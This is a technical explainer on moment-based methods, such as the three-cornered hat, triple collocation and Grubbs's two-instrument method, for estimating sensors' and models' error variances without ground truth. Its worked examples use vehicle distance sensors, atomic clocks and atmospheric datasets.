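# Estimating Predictors' Errors Without Ground-Truth Labels: Moment-Based Methods for Systems That Measure Their Own Mistakes

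## What it means to measure error without the right answers

Error estimation without ground truth is a family of statistical methods. These methods estimate how large the errors of several sensors, algorithms or models are when the correct answers are not available, using how their estimates of the same quantity disagree. Physicists use them on atomic clocks, oceanographers use them on satellite data, and in machine learning they are used to check models already in use.

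*Error Correcting Algorithms for Sparsely Correlated Regressors* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Zahrebelski and Pantridge, 2019) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car. If the car's distance readings start to look odd, either a component is failing or the surroundings have changed so much that the car's models no longer fit them. The distinction matters because a car with one bad camera can fall back on its other sensors, while a car whose models have all stopped fitting the road may have to slow down or stop. The paper calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because judging the components seems to require knowledge of the environment, which the car can get only through those components. Any solution needs at least an estimate of the size of each component's current errors, made while the car is driving.

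### Why the answers are missing

Measuring error is simple arithmetic when the correct answers are known, but in operation they rarely are. A car that estimates its distance to the vehicle ahead, for example, has no tape measurement to check the estimate against. *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I* (Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian, 2010) gives legal and commercial reasons too. Hospitals may train diagnostic models on private patient records and release only the models, and companies sell models as black boxes without the data behind them. *Estimation of Precision of Measurement and Product Variability* (O'Bryon, 1977), a report for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, raises the case of destructive tests, which nobody can repeat to get a better reading. For clocks the obstacle is more basic. *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator* (Gray and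 Allan, 1974) points out that the only way to measure an oscillator's stability is to compare it with other oscillators, which are also unstable.

A test score from before deployment does not solve this problem, because it is an average over the conditions of the test. Donmez and colleagues observe that engineers often train predictors on labelled past examples and then apply them to data with a different distribution, for which the old labels give no accurate estimate of error. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz (2008), in *Autonomous Geometric Precision Error Estimation in Low-Level Computer Vision Tasks*, make the same point about a robot that maps terrain from the air. A sensor may malfunction during the mission, or the light may be poor from certain angles, and no list drawn up beforehand covers such problems. The old score is even less useful for the car's question, because relying on it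 means assuming what is in doubt, that neither the car nor the road has changed.

### Errors and their averages

A *predictor* is any sensor, algorithm or model that estimates an unknown answer. A predictor that outputs a number is a *regressor*, and one that outputs a label from a fixed set is a *classifier*. The *ground truth* is the set of correct answers, and a predictor's *error* on one item is its output minus the correct answer. In the table below, two regressors, A and B, estimate the distance in metres to four objects.

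| Object | True distance | Output of A | Error of A | Output of B | Error of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | +2 | 13 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 19 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | +2 | 29 | −1 | +3 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 39 | −1 | +1 |

*Bias* is the average error. It is 1 metre for A, which reads slightly long on average, and 0 for B. *Error variance* is the average squared deviation of the errors from the bias. A's errors deviate by +1, −1, +1 and −1, so its error variance is 1 square metre. B's deviate by +3, −1, −1 and −1, so its error variance is 3 square metres. *Error covariance* is the average product of the two predictors' deviations on the same item. The products here are 3, 1, −1 and 1, so the covariance is 1 square metre. It is positive because the two predictors' errors have some tendency to rise and fall together. It would be zero if the errors were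 uncorrelated.

All of these are moments or simple combinations of moments. A *moment* is the average of a quantity, or of a product of quantities, over the data. The average error is a first moment, and the average squared error is a second moment. A covariance is the average product of two quantities minus the product of their averages.

In operation, the true distances and both error columns are unknown. The two output columns and the last column, which can be computed from them, are still available.

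### One truth for every predictor

The methods for regressors start from the equation

output = truth + error.

For a single predictor, this only defines error. It becomes informative when we compare predictors under what Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues call the ground truth postulate, the condition that the truth term for a given item is the same for every predictor. Subtracting one output from another then cancels the truth term and leaves only the difference between the errors. For object 3, the outputs differ by 32 − 29 = 3, and the errors differ by 2 − (−1) = 3. We can observe the difference in outputs without knowing the true distance.

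The postulate fails when predictors measure at different times. Suppose a car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 20 metres per second, and its camera takes a reading a tenth of a second before its range finder does. The gap shrinks by 2 metres between the readings, so even perfect instruments would differ by that amount. A method that relies on the postulate will count this difference as error.

Meteorologists face the same problem with spatial scale. An anemometer on a buoy measures the wind at a point, whereas the satellite radar studied in *Scatterometry* (Stoffelen, 1998) averages it over a footprint of 50 kilometres. Similarly, some instruments measure sea temperature at the skin of the water and others measure it in the bulk below. *Triple collocation* (Vogelzang and Stoffelen, 2012) handles such mismatches by defining the truth at the coarsest instrument's scale. Fine detail that the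 two higher-resolution instruments both register then counts as an error they share. This turns the mismatch into an error covariance, whose size the analyst has to find from some other source.

### Why every method must assume something

The outputs of one predictor vary because the quantity itself varies and because the measurements contain errors, and O'Bryon notes that the errors become part of the sample's statistics. If a range finder's readings have a variance of 104 square metres, the true distances may account for 100 and the errors for 4, or the other way round. The readings look the same in both cases. Outside knowledge can help separate the two sources. For example, Donmez and colleagues estimate a single classifier's error rate by assuming that the frequency of each true answer is known, as when the frequency of a disease has been published. Without such knowledge, a predictor's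 errors can't be estimated from its outputs alone.

If a second predictor disagrees with the first, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. According to Vogelzang and Stoffelen, people who validate an instrument against a reference often avoid this problem by treating the reference as perfect and attributing all the scatter to the instrument being tested.

Agreement between predictors proves less than disagreement, because predictors can share the same error. Two cameras with the same faulty calibration may both overestimate every distance by 5 metres, and their outputs will match exactly. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz separate *accuracy* from *precision* for this reason. A terrain map that is perfect except for a shift of one metre to the north has an accuracy error of one metre and no precision error. A shift common to all of a robot's maps cancels out when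 the maps are compared, so the robot can estimate their precision by itself but never their accuracy. A *common error* that changes from item to item also cancels out, such as when a patch of fog lengthens every predictor's estimate of one particular distance.

Adding predictors does not remove the need for assumptions, because the unknowns always outnumber the equations. M predictors have M error variances and M(M − 1)/2 error covariances, for a total of M(M + 1)/2 unknowns. The differences between their outputs supply one independent equation per pair, or M(M − 1)/2, which is always M too few. Two predictors give three unknowns and one equation, three give six and three, and ten give 55 and 45. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz derived this count for elevation maps, and Vogel and Ménard (2023) reached the same one for geophysical datasets in general in *How far can the statistical error estimation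 problem be closed*. With more predictors, the equations cover a larger share of the unknowns, from half with three predictors to about 82 per cent with ten, but the analyst must also supply more facts from outside. Collecting more data by driving longer makes the averages steadier but adds no equations. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions, and without assumptions the error variances are not identifiable.

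The usual assumption is that the errors of different predictors are uncorrelated. With three predictors, this sets three covariances to zero, which supplies exactly the number of missing facts. Gray and Allan considered the assumption mild for clocks, reasoning that an oscillator important enough to measure has probably been properly isolated. It can fail even for clocks, and *Estimating the stability of N clocks with correlations* (2000) warns that correlations can produce misleading or even negative variance estimates. A negative estimate reveals the failure because variance cannot be negative, but a misleading positive estimate can go unnoticed. Two neural networks trained on the same images have nothing like the physical isolation of two clocks, so the assumption needs much more defence in their case.

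### Moments or a full probability model

The *method of moments* expresses averages of the data as formulas in the unknowns, sets those formulas equal to the averages actually computed, and solves for the unknowns. For example, the last column of the table averages 1 metre. By the shared-truth postulate, that average must equal the bias of A minus the bias of B, which gives one equation with two unknowns. Biases of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 0 and −1, or 101 and 100. If we know that B has no bias, A's bias must be 1 metre. The calculation does not depend on the shape of the error distribution.

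The alternative is to write down a full probability model of how the predictors produce their outputs. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for patient records, in which several observers may classify the same patient and the patient's true response is unavailable. Their model gives the probability of any pattern of recorded responses as a function of each observer's error rates, and they look for the rates that make the actual records most probable. To find them, the EM algorithm uses the current error rates to compute how probable each possible true response is for each patient, then recomputes the error rates using those probabilities in place of the true responses. It repeats these two steps until the estimates converge. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". The method of Donmez and colleagues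 also maximises a likelihood, for regressors as well as classifiers, but the distribution of the true answers must be given in advance.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues object that such approaches presuppose a family of probability distributions for the errors, which they argue has worked badly in theory and in practice. The objection seems right for regressors, since the errors of a failing sensor need not follow a bell curve. It is weaker for classifiers, because a table of error rates can describe any single observer who chooses among a few labels. The main assumption for classifiers is *conditional independence*, which means that once the correct answer is fixed, one observer's response carries no information about another's. Moment methods for classifiers commonly make the same assumption. They also have a limitation that Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge, which is that the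 estimates describe one dataset and, without a theory of the errors, provide no basis for generalising to the next.

### A method found several times

The statistician Frank Grubbs published the basic idea in 1948, for several instruments that measure the same items at the same time. O'Bryon, who turned it into a computer program three decades later, explains that Grubbs needed only two instruments because he assumed that their errors were unrelated to the true values and to each other. The covariance between the two sets of readings then estimates the variance of the true values, and any additional variance in an instrument's readings is error. These estimates become unreliable when the items vary a great deal, but using three or more instruments removes that dependence on the items' variation.

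Gray and Allan, at the US National Bureau of Standards, developed the three-instrument version, which physicists now call the three-cornered hat, for atomic clocks. They tried it on a simulation of eight clocks over 800 days, where they could compute the right answer directly. At a sample time of one day, one clock was about ten times as stable as the other seven. Comparing it with those seven still gave a close estimate of its stability, though noise in the reference clocks makes the estimate more uncertain and in extreme cases overwhelms it.

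Stoffelen compared ocean winds from buoys, a satellite radar and a weather forecast model. He allowed the systems to differ in scale as well as in noise, so one could read a few per cent low and another a few per cent high. Under that looser assumption, two systems are no longer enough. The buoys had the largest error variance and the forecast model the smallest, although one might expect the buoys to serve as the standard. This is partly because a buoy measures wind at a point, while the radar measures it over a 50-kilometre footprint. The method is called triple collocation, and Vogel and Ménard state that it and the three-cornered hat arose independently, in different fields.

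Machine learning researchers took up the problem later. In 2008 Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz applied difference equations to elevation maps computed from overlapping aerial photographs, and allowed some pairs of maps to have strongly correlated errors as long as most pairs did not. As late as 2010, 62 years after Grubbs's paper, Donmez and colleagues wrote that error estimation in machine learning had been "studied exclusively using supervised learning techniques", that is, with labels.

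### Three distance estimators in a vehicle

One example illustrates the methods. A vehicle has three predictors that estimate the distance to the car ahead at the same instant. Predictor 1 is a laser range finder with an error variance of 1 square metre. Predictor 2, a pair of stereo cameras, has an error variance of 4, and predictor 3, a neural network that estimates distance from a single image, has 9. Their typical errors are therefore about 1, 2 and 3 metres. We first assume that all three have zero bias and that their errors are uncorrelated.

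At one moment, the true gap is 30 metres and the predictors output 31, 28 and 33. The vehicle's computer stores the three outputs but not the true gap. It can still compute the differences between the outputs: 3 metres between predictors 1 and 2, −2 between 1 and 3, and −5 between 2 and 3. A single set of differences is consistent with almost any combination of errors. Over thousands of moments, however, the typical size of each difference stabilizes, and predictors 2 and 3 turn out to differ more from each other than either does from predictor 1.

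An engineer who averaged the three outputs would get an error variance of (1 + 4 + 9)/9, or about 1.6 square metres, which is worse than that of the laser range finder alone. To do better, the engineer needs the individual variances and can estimate them only from the recorded disagreements between the outputs.

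## Three predictors with independent errors

If the errors of the vehicle's three estimators are uncorrelated, the variances of the pairwise differences between their outputs determine all three error variances. The algebra is short, but it is harder to work out how much data is needed for the results to be useful, especially for the most accurate of the three.

### From differences to error variances

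Let y1 and y2 be the outputs of predictors 1 and 2 on one item, and e1 and e2 their errors. The shared truth cancels in the difference:

y1 − y2 = e1 − e2

Next, subtract from each side its own average over all the items, which removes any constant bias. Then square both sides and average again. The left side becomes the *pairwise difference variance*, D12, which the system can compute from its records. The right side expands into the average squared deviation of e1, plus that of e2, minus twice the average product of the two. These are the error variances v1 and v2 and the error covariance c12, so

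D12 = v1 + v2 − 2c12

This holds exactly for any dataset and any distribution of errors. For example, the differences between regressors A and B in the earlier table were −1, 1, 3 and 1, which average 1 and have a variance of 2. Their errors had variances of 1 and 3 and a covariance of 1, which gives the same result, 1 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 2.

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) points out that the observable side of this equation consists only of moments of the outputs, namely the average square of each predictor's output and the average product of the two outputs. A system can therefore keep a few running totals and discard the individual readings.

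Independence comes in at the next step. Independent errors have zero covariance, which leaves D12 = v1 + v2. In the vehicle D12 is 5 square metres. That fits the true variances of 1 and 4, but it fits 4 and 1 or 2.5 and 2.5 just as well. A third predictor adds one unknown and two equations:

D12 = v1 + v2

D13 = v1 + v3

D23 = v2 + v3

The first two add up to 2v1 + v2 + v3. Subtracting the third leaves 2v1, and so

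v1 = (D12 + D13 − D23)/2

Swapping the numbers gives the formulas for the other two. In the vehicle, D12 is 5, D13 is 10 and D23 is 13:

| Predictor | Calculation | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, laser range finder | (5 + 10 − 13)/2 | 1 |
| 2, stereo cameras | (5 + 13 − 10)/2 | 4 |
| 3, neural network | (10 + 13 − 5)/2 | 9 |

With the three error variances, the engineer can now compute a better average. When predictors are unbiased and their errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are inversely proportional to the error variances. Here the laser gets about 73 per cent of the weight, the cameras 18 and the network 8. The weighted average has an error variance of 0.73 square metres, against 1 for the laser alone and about 1.6 for the plain average. *Evaluating two methods of estimating error variances using simulated data sets* (Rieckh and Anthes, 2018) notes that many weather forecasting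 systems weight their observations by the same rule.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tried this on a photograph in their paper on sparsely correlated regressors. They treated every pixel value as a true answer and made three noisy copies, each noisiest in a different colour channel. They estimated the size of the errors in each channel from the copies alone, then used the estimates to weight the copies. The added noise was uniform, but they report similar results with Gaussian noise.

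### Updating the estimate item by item

The formula for v1 has a second form. Write a for y1 − y2 and b for y1 − y3, both with their averages removed. Then y2 − y3 is b − a, and the formula's three terms become the average of a² + b² − (b − a)², divided by two. Multiplying out leaves the average of ab. In any dataset, then, the estimate of v1 is exactly

the average of (y1 − y2)(y1 − y3), after centring.

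This works because the product equals e1² − e1e2 − e1e3 + e2e3, and the last three terms average to zero when the errors are uncorrelated. A vehicle's computer can update the estimate as soon as each new set of readings arrives, keeping only the running averages of a, b and ab. The estimate is the average of ab minus the product of the averages of a and b.

We can learn very little from a single item, however. When the three predictors output 31, 28 and 33 metres, the product is 3 × (−2) = −6 for the laser, (−3) × (−5) = 15 for the cameras and 2 × 5 = 10 for the network. The actual squared errors are 1, 4 and 9. The laser's product is negative because its reading lies between the other two, as it is for the middle predictor on every item, while the outer two get positive products. If the errors are Gaussian, the laser is in the middle about 45 per cent of the time and the network only about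 21 per cent. The laser's positive and negative products therefore nearly cancel, and its estimate is the small remainder.

### How much data the estimate needs

The *standard error* of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value when one repeats the whole exercise on fresh data. For Gaussian errors it follows from a standard result: the product of two Gaussian quantities with zero mean has a variance equal to the product of their variances plus the square of their covariance. The two quantities here are e1 − e2, with variance v1 + v2, and e1 − e3, with variance v1 + v3. They share only e1, so their covariance is v1. Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, which gives

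standard error of v1 = √{[(v1 + v2)(v1 + v3) + v1²]/n}

For the laser the bracket is 5 × 10 + 1, or 51.

| Predictor | True error variance | Standard error, 100 items | Standard error, 1,000 items | Items for a 10 per cent standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser range finder | 1 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 5,100 |
| Stereo cameras | 4 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 510 |
| Neural network | 9 | 1.45 | 0.46 | 260 |

The most precise predictor's error variance takes by far the most data to estimate. If the true distances were known, 100 items would give the laser's error variance with a standard error of 0.14. Without the true distances, the same standard error requires about 25 times as many items for the laser, but only about 2.5 times as many when all three predictors are equally precise.

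The bracket expands to 2v1² + v1v2 + v1v3 + v2v3. The formula for clocks in *Three-Cornered Hat versus Allan Covariance* (Vernotte, Calosso and Rubiola, 2016) has the same cross terms, but it has 4v1² where independent Gaussian errors give 2v1². The difference hardly matters for a precise predictor such as the laser, whose standard error at 100 items rises from 0.71 to 0.73.

The term v2v3 is important because it does not shrink when predictor 1 improves. Suppose two cheap sensors, each with an error variance of 100, are used to check a sensor whose error variance is 1. With 1,000 items, the standard error is 3.2, more than three times the quantity being estimated. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about a million items. This limits the proposal by Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues that a self-driving car could use many cheap, imprecise sensors to benchmark an expensive, precise one. Their own demonstration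 had plenty of data, with ten simulated regressors estimating the more than one million pixels of a 1,024 by 1,024 image.

Adding more cheap sensors helps. Sjoberg, Anthes and Rieckh (2019), in *The N-Cornered Hat method for Estimating Error Variances between Multiple Data Sets*, show that N datasets give (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 separate three-way estimates of each error variance, and that the natural N-way estimate is their average. With nine cheap sensors and the precise one, there are 36 estimates of the precise sensor's error variance to average. If all the errors are uncorrelated, averaging them reduces the standard error at 1,000 items from 3.2 to about 0.57. That is still over half of the true value, but it is small enough to detect a rise in the precise sensor's error variance to 5.

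All these figures are counts of independent items. A car that takes ten readings a second collects 5,100 in eight and a half minutes, but glare or a wet lens causes errors in many consecutive readings, so the drive yields fewer independent items than readings. Clock specialists account for this by calculating the equivalent degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent items that would carry the same information.

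### Negative estimates

The formula for v1 gives a negative variance, which is impossible, whenever D23 exceeds D12 + D13. This can happen even when every assumption holds. With 100 items, the laser's estimate has a standard error of 0.71 around a true value of 1, so it falls below zero about 8 per cent of the time. With 1,000 items, it almost never does.

Vernotte and Lantz (2018), in *Three-Cornered Hat and Groslambert Covariance*, derived the exact distribution of the variance estimates for Gaussian errors and compared it with ten million simulated runs. In one case, the three clocks had true variances of 0.1, 1 and 10, with only five degrees of freedom per run. The best clock's estimate was negative 47.5 per cent of the time, the middle clock's 26.6 per cent and the worst clock's 0.06 per cent. The best clock's estimates were spread almost evenly around zero, so a run of that length gave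 practically no information about its variance.

At most one of the three estimates can be negative. The estimates for predictors 1 and 2 add up to D12, which is an average of squares, so they cannot both be negative. The same is true of the other pairs, so a negative estimate must be smaller in size than either of the others. With a single degree of freedom, one estimate is always negative, as the laser's was when the outputs were 31, 28 and 33.

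Replacing a negative estimate with zero is a mistake if the estimates will be used as weights, because that predictor would get all the weight even though there was too little data to measure its error variance. A range of plausible values is more useful. To obtain one, Vernotte and Lantz drew ten million random sets of true variances, treating every order of magnitude as equally likely beforehand, and weighted each set by how probable it made the observed estimates. When all three estimates were 1 and there were 20 degrees of freedom, the 95 per cent interval for each clock extended to zero. When one clock's estimate was 10 and the others were 1, the data confined its variance to values near 10. So the data may provide an upper limit on a predictor's error, which safety engineers often need, even when they don't show how good the predictor is.

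The procedure is reliable with about five or more degrees of freedom. With only one degree of freedom, it set the upper limit about a hundred times too low. Vernotte and Lantz described it as a first attempt, and *KLTS* (2019) later gave a rigorous method for computing the intervals.

Correlated errors, like too little data, can make an estimate negative. *Characterization of frequency standard instability by estimation of their covariance matrix* reports real correlations between clocks, caused mainly by their shared environment. The standard error helps to distinguish the two causes. An estimate of −0.3 with a standard error of 0.7 could easily be sampling noise, but the same estimate with a standard error of 0.05 means that an assumption has failed.

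### Atomic clocks

When physicists apply the three-cornered hat to atomic clocks, they have only the differences between clocks, not the individual outputs. They measure each difference by connecting two clocks to an electronic counter. The usual measure of instability is the Allan variance. To compute it, they average a clock's frequency over successive intervals of a chosen length, take the change from each interval to the next, and halve the average squared change. They then substitute the Allan variances of the three pairwise comparisons for D12, D13 and D23, and the same formula gives a value for each clock. Physicists repeat the calculation for many interval lengths, because a clock that is steady from second to second may drift over a day.

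The counters also add noise, which makes the two forms of the estimate differ. In the formula with three variances, each counter's noise inflates the variance of the comparison it makes, so clock 1's estimate is off by half of (noise variance of counter 12 + noise variance of counter 13 − noise variance of counter 23). The product form multiplies readings from two counters whose noises are unrelated, so the noise averages out. Jacques Groslambert and colleagues proposed the product form in the early 1980s, but it attracted little attention because clock comparisons then mostly covered long intervals, over which counter noise is negligible.

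Vernotte and colleagues demonstrated the difference on three cryogenic sapphire oscillators, which are extremely stable over short intervals. The three counters contributed 71, 22 and 7 per cent of the total counter noise. For the third oscillator at an interval of 0.4 seconds, the product form gave a variance of 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰. The three-variance formula gave −1.2 × 10⁻²⁹, which has the wrong sign and is about nine times as large in magnitude. A vehicle's computer adds no noise when it subtracts stored numbers, so for predictors the choice between the two forms is only a matter of convenience.

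Neither form could measure the most stable of the three oscillators over long intervals. Its variance was well below the other two variances, and a recording of fixed length contains few long intervals, so both conditions that lead to negative estimates were present. Vernotte and colleagues had the same problem when they compared two hydrogen masers with an optical frequency comb, a laser-based frequency source. The masers were far steadier than the comb at long intervals, and their estimated variances were negative.

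### Atmospheric data

Atmospheric scientists have tested the method's weaknesses in simulations, where they set the errors themselves and so know the right answer. *The three-cornered hat method for estimating error variances* (Sjoberg, Anthes and Rieckh, 2021) reports such tests and lists sample size, outliers, unequal error sizes, bias and unknown correlations among the factors that limit the method's accuracy. It also examines datasets with different vertical resolutions, which mildly violate the condition that all predictors share one truth. The resulting errors were generally small compared with the random ones, and suitable filtering reduced them further.

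The effects of sample size and unequal errors follow from the standard error formula, and the effect of outliers follows from the product form. Suppose the stereo cameras are wrong by 30 metres on one item out of 1,000. Their estimated variance rises by 900/1,000, or 0.9, which accurately reflects the error. The laser's estimate moves by 30 × (e3 − e1)/1,000, typically about 0.1 in either direction. An outlier therefore mostly affects the estimate for the predictor that produced it, but a shift of 0.1 is still a tenth of the laser's true variance.

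Real data usually come without correct answers to compare against, but a different method can provide a partial check. In *Comparison of Desroziers and Three-Cornered Hat Methods*, Semane, Anthes and colleagues (2022) estimated the errors of satellite soundings of the atmosphere with the three-cornered hat and with the Desroziers method, which weather centres use to diagnose errors in their observations. The results were similar, and Semane and colleagues take this as support for both methods.

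### Two datasets instead of three

Grubbs's two-instrument method does not require a third predictor, which is sometimes hard to obtain. It estimates v1 as the variance of y1 minus the covariance of y1 and y2.

The two-instrument formula is a special case of the three-predictor formula in which the third predictor outputs the same number for every item. D13 is then the variance of y1 and D23 the variance of y2, and the formula for v1 becomes Grubbs's. The third predictor's error is the variation of the true values with the sign reversed, which is why Grubbs had to assume that the errors are unrelated to the true values. The method also needs a lot of data, because the variance of the true values takes the place of v3 in the standard error.

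Suppose the true gaps between the vehicle and the car ahead have a variance of 100 square metres. The bracket in the laser's standard error is then 5 × 101 + 1, or 506, instead of 51. The standard error is 2.2 with 100 items and 0.71 with 1,000, so leaving out the neural network means that ten times as many items are needed for the same precision, even though the network is the worst of the three predictors. The two-instrument method would have the smaller standard error only if the true gaps varied less than the network's errors, as they might in steady motorway traffic. *Another look at the Grubbs estimators* warns that the method often needs very large samples to avoid negative estimates, and shows that reliable advance information about the ratio of the items' variance to the instrument's improves the method considerably.

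Rieckh and Anthes compared the two approaches directly. They used 1,460 vertical humidity profiles from a computer reconstruction of past weather as the truth. The profiles covered a Japanese island four times a day in 2007, and the humidity at each level was expressed as a percentage of the average at that level. They made three artificial datasets by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 10 per cent near the ground, rising to about 44 per cent at high altitude. They then tried to recover the error variances with both methods.

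With all 1,460 profiles and uncorrelated errors, both methods came close to the true values on average, but the two-dataset estimates were visibly noisier. The two-dataset formula assumes that the products of truth and error average to zero, but in this sample their average still reached about 300 squared percentage points at some levels. For comparison, the true error variance ranged from 100 near the ground to about 1,900 high up. When Rieckh and Anthes kept only every tenth profile, leaving 146, both methods became noisier, the two-dataset method much more so.

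They also raised every value in one dataset by 10 per cent of the average humidity. The three-dataset estimates hardly changed. The two-dataset estimates were wrong by about 1,000 squared percentage points, which is ten times the true error variance near the ground. Those estimates were too high for the shifted dataset and too low for the others. Part of the error arises because the version of the formula they tested uses raw averages of squares and products. Centring the data first, as Grubbs's variances and covariances do, removes a constant shift but not the noisy products of truth and error.

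Finally, Rieckh and Anthes applied both methods to real humidity data from weather balloons, satellite soundings and the weather reconstruction. The two-dataset estimates were sometimes negative and sometimes up to five times as large as the three-dataset ones, and a dataset's estimated error depended heavily on which dataset it was paired with. Estimates from different three-dataset combinations agreed much better. Negative estimates and estimates that change with the pairing are suspect even when the true errors are unknown, as they are here. Disagreement between the methods alone would not prove which is wrong. When Rieckh and Anthes gave their simulated datasets biases like those in the real ones, the two-dataset method produced much the same pattern of bad estimates, which suggests that bias was the main cause.

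## Constant bias and differences of scale

The difference method subtracts each output's average before squaring, so a constant bias has no effect on the estimated variances. Bias still matters, because a range finder that overestimates every distance by 2 metres is unsafe however small its error variance. An error of scale, such as reading 10 per cent low at every distance, does affect the estimated variances.

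### Biases relative to one another

Suppose that the vehicle's laser has no bias, the stereo cameras read 0.5 metres long on average and the neural network reads 2 metres long. The averages of the differences between their outputs then give

bias 1 − bias 2 = −0.5

bias 1 − bias 3 = −2

bias 2 − bias 3 = −1.5

The third of these equations is the second minus the first, so the system has rank two: only two of its equations are independent. Biases of 0, 0.5 and 2 satisfy it, and so do −2, −1.5 and 0, or 10, 10.5 and 12, because adding the same number to every bias leaves the differences unchanged. More data does not help, and neither do more predictors, because M predictors give only M − 1 independent equations of this kind for M unknown biases.

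Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues consider a shift common to all the predictors manageable. They are more concerned that the equations do not show which predictor is biased. If the cameras and the network both overestimate a distance by 5 metres and the laser is correct, the differences between their readings are the same as if the laser alone underestimated it by 5 metres. Choosing the solution with the fewest biased predictors would wrongly identify the laser as biased in the first case.

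For this reason they speak of recovering *precision* and not *accuracy*, as in the terrain map example. They argue that engineers can live with this because "accuracy is cheap while precision is expensive". Their example is the zeroing screw on a precision scale, which removes a constant offset, whereas no such adjustment removes scatter. This argument relies on a known reference point. An empty scale should read zero, but a car in traffic has no equivalent.

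An engineer can get a reference point by parking the car 20 metres from a wall. A hundred independent laser readings would give the laser's bias with a standard error of 0.1 metres. The biases of the other two predictors follow from the average differences recorded on the road, even if neither was switched on at the wall. The variance of such an average difference is (v1 + v2)/n (Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues, 2012, *Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization*), so 1,000 items give a standard error of 0.07 metres for the laser and the cameras. The correction is valid only while the common shift stays the same. If a knock pushes the bracket that holds all the sensors back by 10 centimetres, every reading changes by that amount, which leaves the differences between them unchanged.

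### Deriving triple collocation

To allow for differences of scale, geophysicists use the model

output i = a_i + b_i × truth + e_i

where a_i is predictor i's offset, b_i is its *gain* and e_i is a random error that averages zero. A predictor with the right scale has a gain of 1, and one that reads 10 per cent low has a gain of 0.9. The total error, output minus truth, is now a_i + (b_i − 1) × truth + e_i, so part of it depends on the truth.

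Gains other than 1 are common. If a stereo system's software uses the wrong distance between its two cameras, all its readings are wrong by the same percentage. A neural network trained to minimise squared error has a gain below 1 even when the training succeeds. It learns to output the average of the distances that fit an image, which pulls its extreme estimates towards the middle. If the true distances have a variance of 100 and the network's best estimates leave 9 of that unexplained, its outputs have a variance of 91 and its gain is 0.91.

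When gains differ, subtraction no longer removes the truth. If T is the variance of the true values, and v1 and v2 now stand for the variances of the random errors, the pairwise difference variance becomes

D12 = (b1 − b2)²T + v1 + v2

Triple collocation avoids this problem by using the covariances of the outputs themselves. Let C12 be the covariance of outputs 1 and 2, and C11 the variance of output 1. If the random errors are uncorrelated with the truth and with each other, then

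C12 = b1b2T

C13 = b1b3T

C23 = b2b3T

C11 = b1²T + v1

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves b1²T, which is the part of C11 that comes from the truth. The rest is error:

v1 = C11 − C12·C13/C23

Swapping the numbers gives v2 and v3.

Three predictors supply six variances and covariances, but the model has seven unknowns: three gains, three error variances and T. Halving every gain and making T four times as large would leave all six unchanged. McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues (2014) explain in *Extended triple collocation* that the error variances can still be found, because the formulas need only the product b1²T, not b1 and T separately. The analyst can find the gains only as ratios, such as b2/b1 = C23/C13. In practice, the analyst chooses one predictor as the reference, sets its gain to 1 and its offset to 0, and expresses the others relative to it. The offset of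 predictor 2 is then its average output minus b2 times the reference's average output. Two known distances would fix both the common offset and the common gain.

### What the method assumes

Vogelzang and Stoffelen list five assumptions:

- Output and truth are related by a straight line over the whole range of values.
- The reference is unbiased and correctly calibrated.
- Each predictor's random errors have the same variance at every true value.
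- The random errors of different predictors are uncorrelated, apart from any shared component whose size the analyst already knows.
- The random errors are uncorrelated with the truth.

A badly calibrated reference makes the estimated gains and offsets wrong, but doesn't affect the error variances in each predictor's own units. If a predictor's errors grow with distance, the formula gives their average variance over the distances in the data. If the relation between a predictor's output and the true value is curved, a straight-line model is wrong. *Nonparametric triple collocation* generalises the theory to such cases by replacing the usual error and correlation statistics with ones computed from ratios of probabilities.

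The difference method does not need the last assumption when all gains are 1, because the truth cancels. Triple collocation does need it, although an error proportional to the truth counts as part of the gain. Triple collocation also needs the truth to vary. If the gap ahead hardly changes, all three covariances are close to zero, and the formula divides by a small and noisy number.

### A predictor that reads 10 per cent low

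Suppose the true gaps have a variance of 100 square metres and the stereo cameras read 10 per cent low. The random errors still have variances of 1, 4 and 9. The three outputs then have variances of 101, 85 and 109, and covariances C12 = 90, C13 = 100 and C23 = 90. The variances of the pairwise differences are D12 = 6, D13 = 10 and D23 = 14.

| Predictor | Gain | Random error variance | Difference method | Triple collocation |
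|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser range finder | 1 | 1 | (6 + 10 − 14)/2 = 1 | 101 − 90 × 100/90 = 1 |
| Stereo cameras | 0.9 | 4 | (6 + 14 − 10)/2 = 5 | 85 − 90 × 90/100 = 4 |
| Neural network | 1 | 9 | (10 + 14 − 6)/2 = 9 | 109 − 100 × 90/90 = 9 |

The two methods disagree only about the cameras, and the right figure depends on the purpose. If the vehicle uses the cameras' output uncorrected, the right figure is 5, the variance of output minus truth. Random error contributes 4 of this, and the wrong scale contributes 1 (0.1² × 100). An engineer who wants to know whether the cameras have become noisier should use 4, because it does not depend on the traffic. If the variance of the gaps rose to 400, the difference method's figure for the cameras would rise to 8, which could be mistaken for a failure.

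Neither figure is quite right for a weighted average. The engineer should first divide the cameras' output by 0.9, but this also magnifies the random error, whose variance becomes 4/0.81, or about 4.9. Correcting the scale therefore hardly reduces the error variance in this case. Its main benefit is removing the bias, which is −3 metres when the average gap is 30 metres.

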